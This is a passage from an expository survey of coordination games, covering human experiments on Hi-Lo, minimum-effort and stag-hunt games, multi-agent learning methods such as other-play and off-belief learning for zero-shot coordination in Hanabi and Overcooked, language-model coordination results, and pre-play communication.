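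Colman, Pulford and Lawrence (2014), in *Explaining Strategic Coordination*, compared both theories with the Stackelberg heuristic, in which a player chooses as if the partner would foresee the choice. Their two experiments used games in which each player had three or four actions, the players' payoffs differed, and no outcome was obviously best. *Strong Stackelberg reasoning in symmetric games* reports that the results supported the heuristic, but that many players also seemed to use team reasoning or one step of limited-depth reasoning. Faillo and colleagues suspect that the payoff tables were too hard to think about, because many choices looked random or ignored the partner's reasoning.

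Bardsley and Ule found a cleaner way to separate the theories while keeping both players' payoffs identical. Two players each pick a whole number from 1 to 10. If the numbers match, both players win that amount. If they differ, both lose the larger number. The best outcome is for both to pick 10, but against a partner who picks at random, 10 is the worst choice. Picking 10 loses 8 on average, while picking 2 or 3 loses 5.2. Software agents that judged actions by their average results early in training would therefore learn to avoid 10.

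Of 44 participants in Amsterdam, 64 per cent picked 10 when playing with another person, and 7 per cent picked 2 or 3. When a computer picked the partner's number at random, 14 per cent chose 10. So people distinguished a partner who was trying to coordinate from one who was not. They did not respond well to the random partner, though, because their most common choice was 1, which loses slightly more on average than 2 or 3.

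Choosing 10 was also a reasonable bet. If the partner picks 10, every other choice loses 10 anyway. If a player thinks the partner is otherwise equally likely to pick any of the remaining numbers, the player needs to be only about 21 per cent sure that the partner will pick 10 before choosing it too.

In a second experiment, Bardsley and Ule made the best joint number harder to find. For example, one version paid the full amount for a match on 8!/7!, which equals 8, and half the amount for a match on any other number. They expected players to doubt their partners' arithmetic and choose low numbers instead. Across three versions with 90 participants, 44 people chose the best joint number when playing with another person. In a further round, a computer made the partner's choice, and participants knew it would pick the best joint number. Again, 44 of the 90 chose that number.

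Doubts about the partner therefore explain little of the failure. Many people couldn't find the best number. Of those who found it when the computer was choosing for the partner, 83 per cent had also chosen it with a human partner. Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 26 had picked a lower number with the human partner, which suggests some caution, but the effect was small.

### Minimum-effort games

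Larger groups do far worse when effort has a private cost. In *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990), John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil had groups of 14 to 16 people each choose an effort level from 1 to 7. Each person's payoff in dollars was

0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort).

Each person gets $1.30 if everyone chooses 7 and $0.70 if everyone chooses 1. Every common effort level is an equilibrium, because a person who goes higher alone pays for effort that doesn't raise the minimum, and one who goes lower alone lowers the minimum.

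In the first round, about a third of the 107 participants chose an effort level of 7 and only two chose 1. But payoffs depended on the lowest effort in the group, and people who had chosen high numbers soon cut their effort. By the tenth round, 72 per cent chose 1, but most fixed pairs playing the same game reached 7 and stayed there. *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) summarises later work, in which effort in these games tends to settle quickly at the minimum.

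The difference between groups and pairs follows from the payoff rule. Raising one's effort by a step costs $0.10 and returns $0.20 if everyone else's effort is at least as high, so it is worthwhile only if the probability of that is above one half. A player who is 95 per cent sure of a single partner is well above this threshold. In a group of 16, if each of the other 15 people is 95 per cent likely to choose the higher effort, the probability that all of them do is only 46 per cent. Fixed partners also have more influence over later rounds, because each can respond directly to the other.

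These payoffs were not identical, since the person who tries harder bears the whole cost. If the group instead pooled its costs and divided them equally, everyone would receive the same payoff. If one member of a group of 16 then raised their effort by one level, each person would pay only $0.10/16. The increase would be worthwhile if the chance that all the others chose at least that level was above 1/32, which it is even if each of them is only 80 per cent likely to do so. The collapse in the original experiment is therefore poor evidence about what a perfect team of the same size would do.

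Van Huyck and colleagues also ran a few rounds in which effort was free. Payoffs then depended only on the group's minimum, so all players received the same amount, and nearly everyone chose 7. Effort fell again once the cost returned. But free effort makes the problem easy, because choosing 7 can't make anyone worse off. In the three-agent game, an agent that moves to A alone reduces everyone's payoff from 6 to 3. No group in the minimum-effort experiments faced a shared penalty of that kind.

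### Getting out without talking

Researchers later found several ways to avoid or reverse the collapse without letting people talk, all in minimum-effort games with a private cost.

Roberto Weber (2006), in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, started with pairs, which usually coordinate well, and gradually added people until there were 12. Some of these groups kept their effort well above the level reached by groups that started at full size. Newcomers to these groups had seen the group's record. When newcomers hadn't seen it, they had no reason to expect high effort from people they hadn't played with, and the groups collapsed. The method gives each newcomer grounds for confidence before one cautious choice can do any damage, but the large group's equilibrium remains just as fragile.

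Jordi Brandts and David Cooper (2006), in *A Change Would Do You Good*, studied groups that had already failed to coordinate. Four "employees" each chose how many hours to work. Each lost 5 points for every hour they worked and gained a bonus for every hour worked by the person who worked least. With a bonus of 6 points, most groups fell to low effort. After ten rounds, Brandts and Cooper raised the bonus to 8, 10 or 14, and effort generally improved.

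A higher bonus reduces how confident each employee must be that the others will work more. At a bonus of 6, working more is worthwhile only if the other three are more than 5/6 likely to do the same, while at 8 the threshold is 5/8 and at 14 it is 5/14. Small increases did about as well as large ones, however, and later cuts in the bonus had little effect on groups that had recovered, so the lower threshold is not the whole explanation. The change itself seems to have given people a shared occasion to try again, and past success seems to have kept them working more.

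Arno Riedl, Ingrid Rohde and Martin Strobel (2016), in *Efficient Coordination in Weakest-Link Games*, let people choose whom to interact with. Groups of every size reached the highest effort, because people who worked hard excluded those who didn't, and the excluded people learned to work harder. Exclusion works as a threat only when players have separate payoffs. A member of a true team shares the result even if the others refuse to deal with them, so exclusion doesn't punish them. It could still protect the team from an unreliable member if the task can go ahead with fewer people.

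### Stag hunts

In a two-player stag hunt, the cautious choice protects only the player who makes it. The first experiment, by Russell Cooper and colleagues (1992), used payoffs equivalent to 10 each if both players chose stag, 8 for anyone who chose hare, whatever the partner did, and nothing for a player who chose stag alone. Choosing stag was better only if a player was more than 80 per cent sure that the partner would choose it too. Thirty people played 22 rounds with changing partners, and the share choosing stag fell from 57 per cent in the first round to 3 per cent in the last.

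Splitting the catch equally between the two hunters would change this game too. A mismatch would give them 4 each, and the confidence required to hunt stag would fall from 80 to 40 per cent. None of the main stag-hunt experiments pooled earnings in this way, so they concern common-interest games, not identical-interest ones.

The confidence threshold isn't the only thing that matters. Battalio, Larry Samuelson and Van Huyck (2001) ran three games in which it was always 80 per cent. Both-stag paid 45 and a lone stag hunter got nothing, but the payoffs for hare differed:

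| | Both choose hare | Hare when the partner chooses stag | Gain from stag if the partner chooses it with probability p |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Strong incentive** | 40 | 35 | 50(p − 0.8) |
| **Medium incentive** | 20 | 40 | 25(p − 0.8) |
| **Weak incentive** | 12 | 42 | 15(p − 0.8) |

The last column shows what a player could gain or lose by choosing stag. With the strong incentive, the wrong choice loses a player more, so people learn the best response faster. Fewer than 80 per cent usually choose stag at the start, which makes hare the best response, so stronger incentives reduced coordination on stag. On average across all sessions, the share choosing stag fell from 63 to 24 per cent over 75 rounds.

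Dal Bó and colleagues pooled data from eight experiments with 970 people. Payoff dominance failed as a prediction, since nobody chose stag by the eighth round in two of the 18 treatments. Risk dominance did better on average, but in some sessions where hare was risk-dominant, everybody had moved to stag by round 8. The size of stag's basin of attraction, meaning the highest probability of the partner choosing hare at which stag is still the better choice, was more informative. Stag is risk-dominant when this probability exceeds 50 per cent.

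Most of the earlier games had basins of similar size, so Dal Bó and colleagues ran a new experiment in which people played 16 stag hunts at once, for 15 rounds, with a new partner each round. The payoff was always 90 when both players chose stag and 60 when both chose hare. The table shows the percentage of people who chose stag in the last round, with the size of stag's basin in brackets, also as a percentage.

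| | Lone stag hunter gets 40 | Gets 30 | Gets 20 | Gets 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Partner on hare gets 85** | 50 (20) | 21 (14) | 11 (11) | 9 (9) |
| **Partner on hare gets 65** | 84 (56) | 36 (45) | 20 (38) | 10 (33) |
| **Partner on hare gets 45** | 96 (69) | 80 (60) | 40 (53) | 19 (47) |
| **Partner on hare gets 25** | 97 (76) | 96 (68) | 91 (62) | 57 (56) |

Players usually chose stag more often as its basin grew, especially above 50 per cent. One exception is the top left game, where the basin is only 20 per cent but half the players chose stag, more than in the game with a basin of 53 per cent. One likely reason is that a lone stag hunter there still gets 40, which limits the loss from a failed attempt.

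Two games in the bottom row are about as close as the stag-hunt experiments come to a perfect team, because a mismatch pays the players almost the same amount, 25 to one and 20 or 30 to the other. The share of players choosing stag rose from 73 to 91 per cent in one game and from 81 to 96 per cent in the other. A moderate difference in payoffs made coordination unreliable. When the lone stag hunter got 10 and the partner 25, more than 90 per cent chose stag in one session, but the share fell below 20 per cent in another.

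When Dal Bó and colleagues ran two of the 16 games on their own, people chose stag considerably more often than they did with the same payoffs when they saw all 16 games together. In one of the two, stag reached high levels even though hare was risk-dominant. The effect persisted when the researchers added three more actions to the games run alone, so the complexity of the payoff table probably wasn't the cause. Paying people in lottery tickets, to cancel out differences in their attitudes to risk, had no consistent effect.

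### The size of the prize

Silva (2024), in *Coordination in stag hunt games*, argues that the basin misses how much better the good equilibrium is. The best evidence is a pair of games that Kendall ran in 2022. Measured from what a lone stag hunter gets, the payoffs were:

| | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|
| **Both choose stag** | 14 | 84 |
| **Both choose hare** | 13 | 13 |
| **Hare when the partner chooses stag** | 3 | 73 |
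| **Stag when the partner chooses hare** | 0 | 0 |
| **Share choosing stag in round 1** | 64% | 81% |
| **Share choosing stag in round 75** | 50% | 88% |

Both-stag paid 71 more than both-hare in one game and 1 more in the other, and people chose stag far more often in the first. Theories built entirely on best responses can't explain this difference. In either game, a player loses 11 by switching alone from both-stag and 13 by switching alone from both-hare. The basins of attraction are therefore the same, and a player who only compares their own two actions should see no difference between the games.

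Silva's alternative is a ratio called *relative salience*. Rescale the payoffs so that both-stag is worth 1 and a lone stag hunter gets 0. Let α be the payoff from both-hare and β the payoff from hare when the partner chooses stag. The ratio is

[e / (e + e^α)] ÷ [e^α / (e^α + e^(1−β))].

The first part measures the appeal of stag's payoff, and the second the appeal of hare's safety. The ratio is 0.97 in Kendall's first game and 1.38 in the second. Across ten experiments with 33 games and about 2,500 people, the ratio predicted choices better than basin size did, particularly in the last round. Most people ended up choosing hare when the ratio was below 1, but on average it had to exceed about 1.15 for a majority to keep choosing stag.

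The name "salience" is slightly overstated, because Silva calculates it from payoffs and doesn't measure what players noticed. The data also exclude games where stag is risk-dominant, and therefore every two-player, two-action game with identical payoffs and a unique best equilibrium. In such a game both players get the same payoff from a mismatch, so β is 0 and the ratio simplifies to e^(1−α). This is always above 1, and for Hi-Lo it is 1.65, which is at least consistent with what people do.

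Kendall's comparison isn't possible in an identical-interest game. The second game differs from the first by giving each player an extra 70 whenever the partner chooses stag, which doesn't change anyone's incentives. When players always receive identical payoffs, a change that doesn't affect any player's loss from switching alone must add the same amount to every outcome. Raising the best equilibrium's payoff relative to every other outcome therefore always increases the loss when one player switches.

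### Language models in games with different payoffs

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) suggests that language models differ much less in coordination games than in games with a conflict of interest. Affonso tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, each played for five to twenty rounds. The models played against one another and against fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat. They saw the full history of play, and the names of the options were randomised. Their coordination rates ranged from 62 to 85 per cent, while their cooperation rates in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

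Players in the prisoner's dilemma do not have identical payoffs, and most of the variation in how models play it concerns whether a model will give up a gain of its own. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, for instance, cooperated 87 per cent of the time in the first round of ten and never in the last, when its partner could no longer retaliate. When players share one payoff, a model gains nothing from such a switch. A model that consistently defects in the dilemma may still be a good partner in Hi-Lo, so its cooperation score is a poor guide to how it would behave in a team.

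The coordination rates are more relevant but still hard to interpret. An average over several kinds of game doesn't show how often models reached the better of two equilibria, and two models that always choose hare coordinate perfectly on the worse one. Newer models have also replaced the ones Affonso tested, and behaviour can change quickly between versions. In the cooperation results, the rate fell from 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano, but rose from 8.3 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash.

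Sinishaw and colleagues' tests of identical copies are more relevant to teams, because they score the joint outcome. The human experiments suggest a harder test, the game with payoffs of 10, 10 and 9. Two copies of a model that share a habit, such as picking the first option, could both choose the same 10 if they see the options in the same order. If each sees a different random order, they need to recognise that 9 is the most they can reliably get, which only about one person in seven did at Trento.

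## Symmetry and teams whose members were trained apart

Similar reasoning helps copies of a model match each other's actions, but many tasks need team members to do different things. Two copies with the same policy and the same information can't settle which of them takes which role. Conventions can also be symmetric. If two are equally good, separately trained teams may each learn a different one and fail to coordinate when their members are mixed. In both cases, the team can miss the best payoff even when every agent can identify it.

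### Identical agents in different roles

Emmons and colleagues illustrate the problem of roles with two self-driving taxis. One group of passengers needs to go home and another needs to go to work. The team gets a payoff of 2 if the taxis serve different groups and 1 if both serve the same group.

Suppose both taxis follow the same policy, which chooses the work group with probability p. They serve different groups with probability 2p(1 − p), so their expected payoff is 1 + 2p(1 − p). The best shared policy is a coin toss (p = 1/2), which earns 1.5, or 0.5 less than assigning the taxis different roles.

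Neither taxi can improve on the coin toss alone, because if one tosses a coin, the other expects 1.5 whatever it does. The coin toss is a Pareto-dominated equilibrium. Emmons and colleagues prove that something similar holds in every identical-interest game: any local optimum among symmetric strategies is a Nash equilibrium. Strategies are symmetric if interchangeable players all use the same probabilities. They are a local optimum if no small change that preserves the symmetry raises the payoff. The proof runs roughly as follows:

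1. Suppose a shared policy is a local optimum, but one of n interchangeable agents could gain g on average by switching alone to action a.
2. Instead, let all n agents shift a small probability ε to action a.
3. With probability of about nε, exactly one agent changes its action as a result, which raises the payoff by g on average. The probability that two or more change is only of order ε².
4. If ε is small enough, the gain of about nεg outweighs any loss from several agents changing at once. A small symmetric change therefore raises the payoff, which contradicts step 1.

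This matters in practice because designers often train one neural network and give every agent a copy. If training has reached a local optimum, the team can improve only if at least two agents change. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the optimum is good. In the three-agent game, always choosing B is a local optimum among shared policies, but it yields 6 instead of 8.

Two taxis can do better than the coin toss by changing their probabilities in opposite directions. If one chooses work with probability 1/2 + d and the other with probability 1/2 − d, their expected payoff rises to 1.5 + 2d². If both change by d in the same direction, it falls to 1.5 − 2d². Emmons and colleagues prove that, except in degenerate games such as those where randomising makes no difference to the payoff, small asymmetric joint changes can improve a symmetric local optimum exactly when at least one agent randomises.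 In their tests on games with random payoffs, the best shared policy they found involved randomising in 36 to 60 per cent of games, depending on the number of players and actions.

Separate roles aren't always worth attempting. In another of their examples, ten robots get 1 if they all choose a, slightly more than 1 if exactly one chooses b and the other nine choose c, and 0 otherwise. Robots with a shared policy could each choose b with probability 1/10 and c otherwise, but exactly one would choose b only 39 per cent of the time. Unless the reward for splitting roles is more than about 2.6, the robots do better if they all choose a. This equilibrium is Pareto-dominated, but small joint changes can't improve it because no robot randomises.

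Agents that share a policy can still behave differently if they observe different things. If the taxis are numbered, the policy can send the lower-numbered taxi to the home group and the other to the work group, and the team gets 2. A random draw works almost as well if both taxis can see the results. If each taxi draws a number from 1 to 100, the one with the lower number goes to the home group, and they toss coins after a tie, the expected payoff is 1.995. A draw that the other taxi can't see is no better than a coin toss.

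### Conventions that fail with a new partner

Suppose a sender sees either a cat or a dog and turns a light on or off. A receiver sees only the light and names the animal. Both get 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Two conventions work perfectly. Either "on" means cat and "off" means dog, or the reverse. Agents that train together settle on one of these and score 1.

If a sender that turns the light on for cat meets a receiver that takes "on" to mean dog, every answer is wrong and they score 0. If half of all teams use each convention, a sender and receiver from different teams average 1/2, which is no better than guessing without the light. More training within each team wouldn't help, since each has already reached a best equilibrium.

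An agent's *self-play* score is its result with its training partners, and its *cross-play* score is its result with agents from separate training runs. A large gap between the two usually means the agents rely on arbitrary conventions.

Overcooked and Hanabi have become standard tests, and *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) describes both. In Overcooked, cooks share a kitchen and must gather ingredients, cook them and deliver the meals. In Hanabi, players try to lay out coloured, numbered cards in order, for a maximum score of 25. Each player sees only the other players' cards, and they can give a limited number of hints about colour or number. Hanabi lends itself to private codes because a hint can carry a second meaning. For example, a team might use "this card is red" to mean "play your oldest card".

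In Overcooked, how much agents' scores drop when they play with separately trained partners (cross-play) depends on the kitchen. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), agents trained by a standard self-play method scored 253 with their own partners and 187 with separately trained ones in Cramped Room. The scores were 287 and 41 in Coordination Ring, and 158 and 32 in Counter Circuit. The paper's own training method had the highest cross-play score in all five kitchens tested.

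### Other-play

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, proposed a way to make agents meet this problem during training:

1. The designer lists the relabellings that leave the game unchanged. In Hanabi, these are the ways of swapping the five colours.
2. In each training game, every agent sees the game through its own randomly chosen relabelling, so one agent's red may be another's blue.
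3. The agents learn as usual to raise their shared score.

A code that depends on particular colours now fails in training, as it would with a partner trained separately, so the agents learn not to use it.

Hu and colleagues illustrate the effect with ten levers. Two players get 1 if they pull the same one of nine levers, 0.9 if they both pull the tenth, and nothing if they pull different levers. This is a larger version of the game with payoffs of 10, 10 and 9. Self-play agents learn to pull one of the nine better levers, and match a separately trained partner about one time in nine. In other-play training, each of those levers yields only 1/9 on average, so the agents learn to pull the tenth, the only one they can single out. The cat-and-dog game with only a light has no such fallback, so other-play can't raise its average above 1/2.

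Other-play requires the designer to know the game's symmetries. In *Expected Return Symmetries*, Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025) instead learn transformations that turn one optimal policy into another. These cover cases that exact relabelling misses. For example, one convention might give a reward of 1 immediately and another the same reward a step later. No relabelling maps the first onto the second, but separately trained agents could learn either. Muglich and colleagues found that these broader symmetries improved cross-play more than exact ones.

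### Coordination without labels

*A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) formalizes the idea behind other-play as a problem called *label-free coordination*. Several designers receive the same game, each with its own random labels. Each trains a team with the same agreed algorithm and contributes one agent to a mixed team. The task is to find the algorithm that gives mixed teams the highest expected score.

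Other-play doesn't always solve this problem. Suppose two players choose between two levers twice, getting 1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch, and see each other's first choice before making the second. With no labels, they choose at random in the first round. If they match, they can match again by both repeating their choice or both switching. Two players who follow the same rule average 1/2 in total. If one repeats and the other switches, they average −1/2. The two rules score equally under other-play, so separate training runs can end with different ones.

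Treutlein and colleagues add a tie-breaker. Each designer trains several policies, scores the play they produce with an agreed random function that ignores labels, and keeps the policy with the highest score. Treutlein and colleagues prove that this is optimal for label-free coordination, but argue that it defeats the purpose because the random function is itself an arbitrary convention. They would prefer designers to share only general ideas, such as repeating what worked, and no seeds, parameters or code. They concede that the line between an idea and a detail is vague. Their objection matters little for companies that can agree on a random seed, since the seed lets them choose compatible policies.

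Small differences in code could also make agents incompatible, even if their designers use the same method. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (*Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, 2026) trained other-play agents with 11 usable versions of the code in Yokai, another cooperative game. Agents from the same version averaged 4.89 with each other, and agents from different versions averaged 4.85. This is reassuring, though one research group wrote all the versions, and independent companies' versions would probably differ more.

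### Off-belief learning

Relabelling removes codes based on symmetry, but agents can invent others. For example, a hint about any colour could mean "play your fifth card", which works however the colours are swapped. *Off-belief learning*, from Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, removes hidden meanings more directly:

1. Start with a policy that acts at random.
2. When an agent interprets what its partner has done, it assumes that the partner was following this random policy. A hint that a card is green then reveals only that the card is green.
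3. When the agent plans ahead, it assumes that everyone will act well from now on, using the new policy that it is learning.
4. Once training has finished, put the new policy in place of the random one in step 2 and repeat. At this second level, agents assume that partners tend to share useful facts, so a hint can reasonably suggest that a card is worth playing.

Hu and colleagues test this in a richer version of the cat-and-dog game. Alice sees the animal and can signal with the light, end the game for 1 point, or give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the animal too. Bob can take 0.5 points or name the animal, which scores 10 if he is right and −10 if he is wrong. Self-play agents use the light, scoring 10 when their codes agree and −10 when they don't. Off-belief agents treat the light as uninformative, so Alice removes the barrier and they reliably score 5.

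A level-1 reasoner does worse than this. If Alice expects Bob to act at random, she has no reason to give up reward to show him the animal, so she ends the game for a reward of 1. Off-belief learning avoids this because it treats only past actions as random.

Hu and colleagues prove that in games where players take turns, off-belief learning leads from each starting policy to a single result, so separate training runs should agree. When players choose simultaneously and only once, there are no past actions to reinterpret, so the method is the same as self-play. Designers can impose an artificial order of moves, but the order they choose may affect the result. Off-belief learning is therefore not a general solution to games like Hi-Lo.

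### Varied partners and more randomness

Another approach is to train an agent with many different partners. In *fictitious co-play*, researchers train a population of self-play agents, save copies at several stages, and then train a new agent to do well with all of them. The new agent learns to cope with different habits, but its partners may all have bad ones. Treutlein and colleagues point out that in the ten-lever game, the best response to a varied self-play population is to choose among the nine better levers. An agent trained this way never learns to choose the lever that pays 0.9.

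Most of this work concerns pairs. Abderezaei, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Zero-Shot Coordination between Teams of Agents*, extended Overcooked to up to five players and mixed a trained team with unfamiliar collaborators. Their method coordinated better than self-play, both within the team and with the outsiders.

A much simpler change, a larger *entropy* bonus, worked very well in Hanabi. Standard training methods often include this bonus, which rewards some randomness in the choice of actions. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) prove in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* that if the bonus is large enough, exact gradient learning with a separate parameter for every choice always ends at the same joint policy, which treats symmetric options alike. In a one-step game, this happens because entropy is concave, so adding enough of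 it turns a payoff function with several peaks into one with a single peak. After training, the agents drop the randomness and always take the action to which their policy gives the highest probability.

The table gives average scores in two-player Hanabi.

| Training method | Year | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary self-play** | 2020 | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| **Other-play** | 2020 | 23.93 | 15.32 |
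| **Other-play, also predicting which cards are playable** | 2020 | 24.06 | 22.07 |
| **Off-belief learning, level 1** | 2021 | 20.92 | 20.85 |
| **Off-belief learning, level 4** | 2021 | 24.10 | 23.76 |
| **Self-play, small entropy bonus** | 2025 | 24.51 | 15.45 |
| **Self-play, larger entropy bonus** | 2025 | 24.48 | 24.45 |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the 2020 agents also had a different network design that made cross-play harder. The last two rows differ only in the size of the bonus. With four players, raising it from 0.01 to 0.05 lifted the cross-play score from 0.31 to 24.10. An ordinary training setting therefore accounted for some of the gap that researchers had built specialised methods to close.

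The larger bonus doesn't work in every game. In Yokai, it closed the gap only when it was so large that agents could barely learn the game. Forkel and colleagues also examine a cat-and-dog game in which Alice loses 8 points by showing Bob the animal and earns 1 by ending the game. Showing him would yield 2 points overall if he didn't err, but during training the bonus makes him err too often for Alice to risk the loss, so she learns to end the game instead.

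### Playing with people

A good cross-play score doesn't guarantee that an agent will play well with people. In Hu and colleagues' 2021 experiments, other-play agents averaged 21.77 in cross-play but only 8.55 with an agent trained to imitate human players. Level-4 off-belief agents averaged 23.76 in cross-play and 16.76 with the imitation agent.

In the 2020 study of other-play, 20 members of a board-game club each played Hanabi once with an other-play agent and once with a leading self-play agent. With the other-play agent, they averaged 15.75 points and lost 45 per cent of games by running out of lives. With the self-play agent, they averaged 9.15 points and lost 85 per cent of games that way. Both averages include points scored before a loss.

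People also rely on conventions that strangers may not share. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) reports anonymous games in which experts with more than 500 hours of play, and two AI agents, joined partners of varying skill. Both AI agents outscored the experts overall, but the experts did clearly better when their partners were also experts. Each group had only a small number of games. Many advanced players mostly play with people they know, so they can refine their strategies together, much as self-play agents do.

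Tests with people are expensive, so Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, built human-like test partners from more than 100,000 two-player games on a Hanabi website. Paired with each other, these partners averaged 22.76. Other agents scored as follows with them:

| Training method | Average score |
|---|---|
| **Off-belief learning** | 21.04 |
| **Best response to an imitation of people** | 19.41 |
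| **Fictitious co-play** | 14.01 |
| **Other-play** | 13.91 |
| **Ordinary self-play** | 10.16 |

Off-belief learning ranked first without using any human games. The second method learned from 1,858 human games, and when Dizdarević and colleagues trained it on the full collection, its score rose to 22.59. So human examples help a great deal if there are enough of them. The test partners imitate players from one online community with its own conventions, so these scores may not carry over to play with other people.

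### Language models and the price of caution

In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested language models on the cat-and-dog game with the barrier and eight other small coordination problems. Pairs of different models mostly scored well below the guaranteed 5 in the cat-and-dog game. In one such game, Google's Gemini 3 Pro recognised that any code was arbitrary but still used "on" for cat, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 decided that "on" naturally meant dog.

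The models performed worse when told that they were playing with a copy of themselves. As Alice, GPT-5.2 went from removing the barrier about 75 per cent of the time to about 5 per cent. Otherwise it turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, which gave Bob no information. Greater capability did not reliably help. More reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 remove the barrier more often, but the newer GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2.

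Hayler and colleagues then gave every model the same written rule to avoid any signalling code that an equivalent code could replace. The models now consistently removed the barrier. Of the nine problems, the rule reduced failures in six for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. However, it also made the models too cautious, and they kept choosing the safe option in games that gave them time to establish a code together.

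How much a team loses by avoiding arbitrary conventions depends on the game. In Hanabi, level-1 off-belief agents, which use no conventions, score about 3.6 points less than the best self-play agents. Most of that loss is avoidable, since later levels and the larger entropy bonus produce conventions that separately trained agents share. In the cat-and-dog game, avoiding the light halves the payoff from 10 to 5, and reasoning about the payoffs cannot recover the difference. If Bob shares Alice's code with probability q, using the light yields 20q − 10 on average, so it beats removing the barrier only when q is above 3/4. Without an agreement, q is 1/2. A single message before the game, establishing that "on" means cat, would raise it to 1.

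Names can sometimes replace that message because they let agents tell symmetric options apart. In one of Hayler and colleagues' games, programs written by different models almost always coordinated by matching letters to numbers in order, while methods that ignore labels are limited to a safe option with a lower payoff. But translation can reverse such an order. "Cat" comes before "dog" in English, but "Hund" (dog) comes before "Katze" (cat) in German, so two agents following an alphabetical rule would use opposite codes if one had instructions in English and the other in German.

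## Communication, leadership and repeated play

A message can settle which of two equally good codes a pair will use. Moving a group from a worse equilibrium to a better one is harder, because the group's expectations already coordinate its members' choices. Three changes to the game might move the group: players can talk before they choose, one of them can choose first in view of the others, or they can play many times. We assume throughout that sending a message does not itself affect payoffs and that everyone understands the messages.

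### Who gains from a false message

The economist Joseph Farrell argued in 1988 that in a stag hunt, one player's announcement should be enough to get both players to hunt stag. If the partner believes the message "I will hunt stag", they hunt stag too, and the sender then does best to keep their word. Game theorists call such a message *self-committing*.

Aumann's 1990 objection sets a stricter standard. In his stag hunt, a player who plans to hunt hare would also announce stag, so the announcement does not show what the player will do. Ellingsen and Östling, in *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?*, describe the message as self-committing but not *self-signalling*. A message is self-signalling if the sender wants the partner to believe it only when it is true.

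With two actions and identical payoffs, the objection fails because a player who intends B wants the partner to choose B too. It also fails for two players with any number of actions. A partner who believes an announcement picks the reply that maximises the common payoff given the announced action. If the announcement is true, the sender wants that same reply, so lying cannot increase the sender's payoff.

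### Why talk still guarantees nothing

Kim and Sobel (1995), in *An Evolutionary Approach to Pre-Play Communication*, point out that messages with no direct effect on payoffs can never eliminate an equilibrium, since players can always ignore them. Suppose both Hi-Lo players ignore every message and choose Low. Announcing High changes nothing, and choosing High alone yields 0, so neither player gains by deviating.

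A partner can be right to ignore a message even when the sender has no reason to lie. A sender who expects to be ignored will choose Low whatever they announced, and a partner who knows this is right to ignore the announcement. Hodgson's argument about promises has the same circularity. Farrell and Matthew Rabin avoid it by assuming that listeners take messages literally unless the sender's incentives give them a reason not to. This assumption is sensible for people who share a language, but it does not follow from rationality.

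Another approach keeps only equilibria that would survive further talk. Heller and Kuzmics (2020), in *Renegotiation and Coordination with Private Values*, study players who know only their own preferences between the coordinated outcomes. In the equilibria that pass this test, players never miscoordinate, and they choose the outcome they both prefer whenever there is one, as there always is for a team. However, the test assumes that further talk would work, which is the point in dispute.

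Ellingsen and Östling study how players with limited depth of reasoning use messages. In their model, level-0 players choose at random but announce their choice truthfully, so level-1 players believe the messages they receive. When both players are at level 2 or above, they reach the best equilibrium in every two-player common-interest game.

Two level-1 players can do worse with talk than without it. Each plans to follow the other's message but thinks the other isn't listening, and so announces High or Low at random. In Hi-Lo they match half the time and receive an average payoff of 0.75. Without messages, both would have chosen High and received 2.

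In the three-agent game, it also matters how many agents speak. Ellingsen and Östling prove that talk by everyone leads larger groups to the best outcome in some common-interest games, including minimum-effort games. They require that a player never loses when others choose a higher action, and the three-agent game breaks that condition, because a lone move to A lowers everyone's payoff from 6 to 3. Working through their model there gives the following:

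- If all three speak, a level-2 agent expects the others to announce at random and to choose A only if both messages they receive are A. Announcing A yields 5 on average and announcing B yields 6. The agent announces B, and the team gets 6 at every higher level too.
- If one agent speaks, a level-1 listener who hears "A" and thinks the other listener will choose at random expects 4 from A and 1.5 from B. A level-2 speaker foresees this and announces A, and the team gets 8.

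### Unused messages and the secret handshake

Communication can move a population away from a bad equilibrium. Suppose everyone sends the same message and chooses Low. A few newcomers send a different message, choose High with anyone else who sends it, and choose Low with everyone else. They get 1 with the old members and 2 with each other, so they spread. Arthur Robson described this "secret handshake" in 1990, and Wärneryd applied the idea to coordination games in *Evolutionary Stability in Unanimity Games with Cheap Talk* (1991).

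In Kim and Sobel's version, members of a finite population change strategy one at a time, so it doesn't need several newcomers at once. A member switches only to a strategy that does at least as well against the current population.

1. Everyone sends the same message and chooses Low whatever they hear.
2. A member switches to a strategy that would answer an unused message with High. Nobody sends that message, so the switch costs nothing, and others may drift the same way.
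3. Once everybody would answer it with High, a member who sends it and chooses High gets 2 instead of 1. Others follow.
4. When every pair gets 2, any change that lowers a member's payoff is ruled out, so the population stays there.

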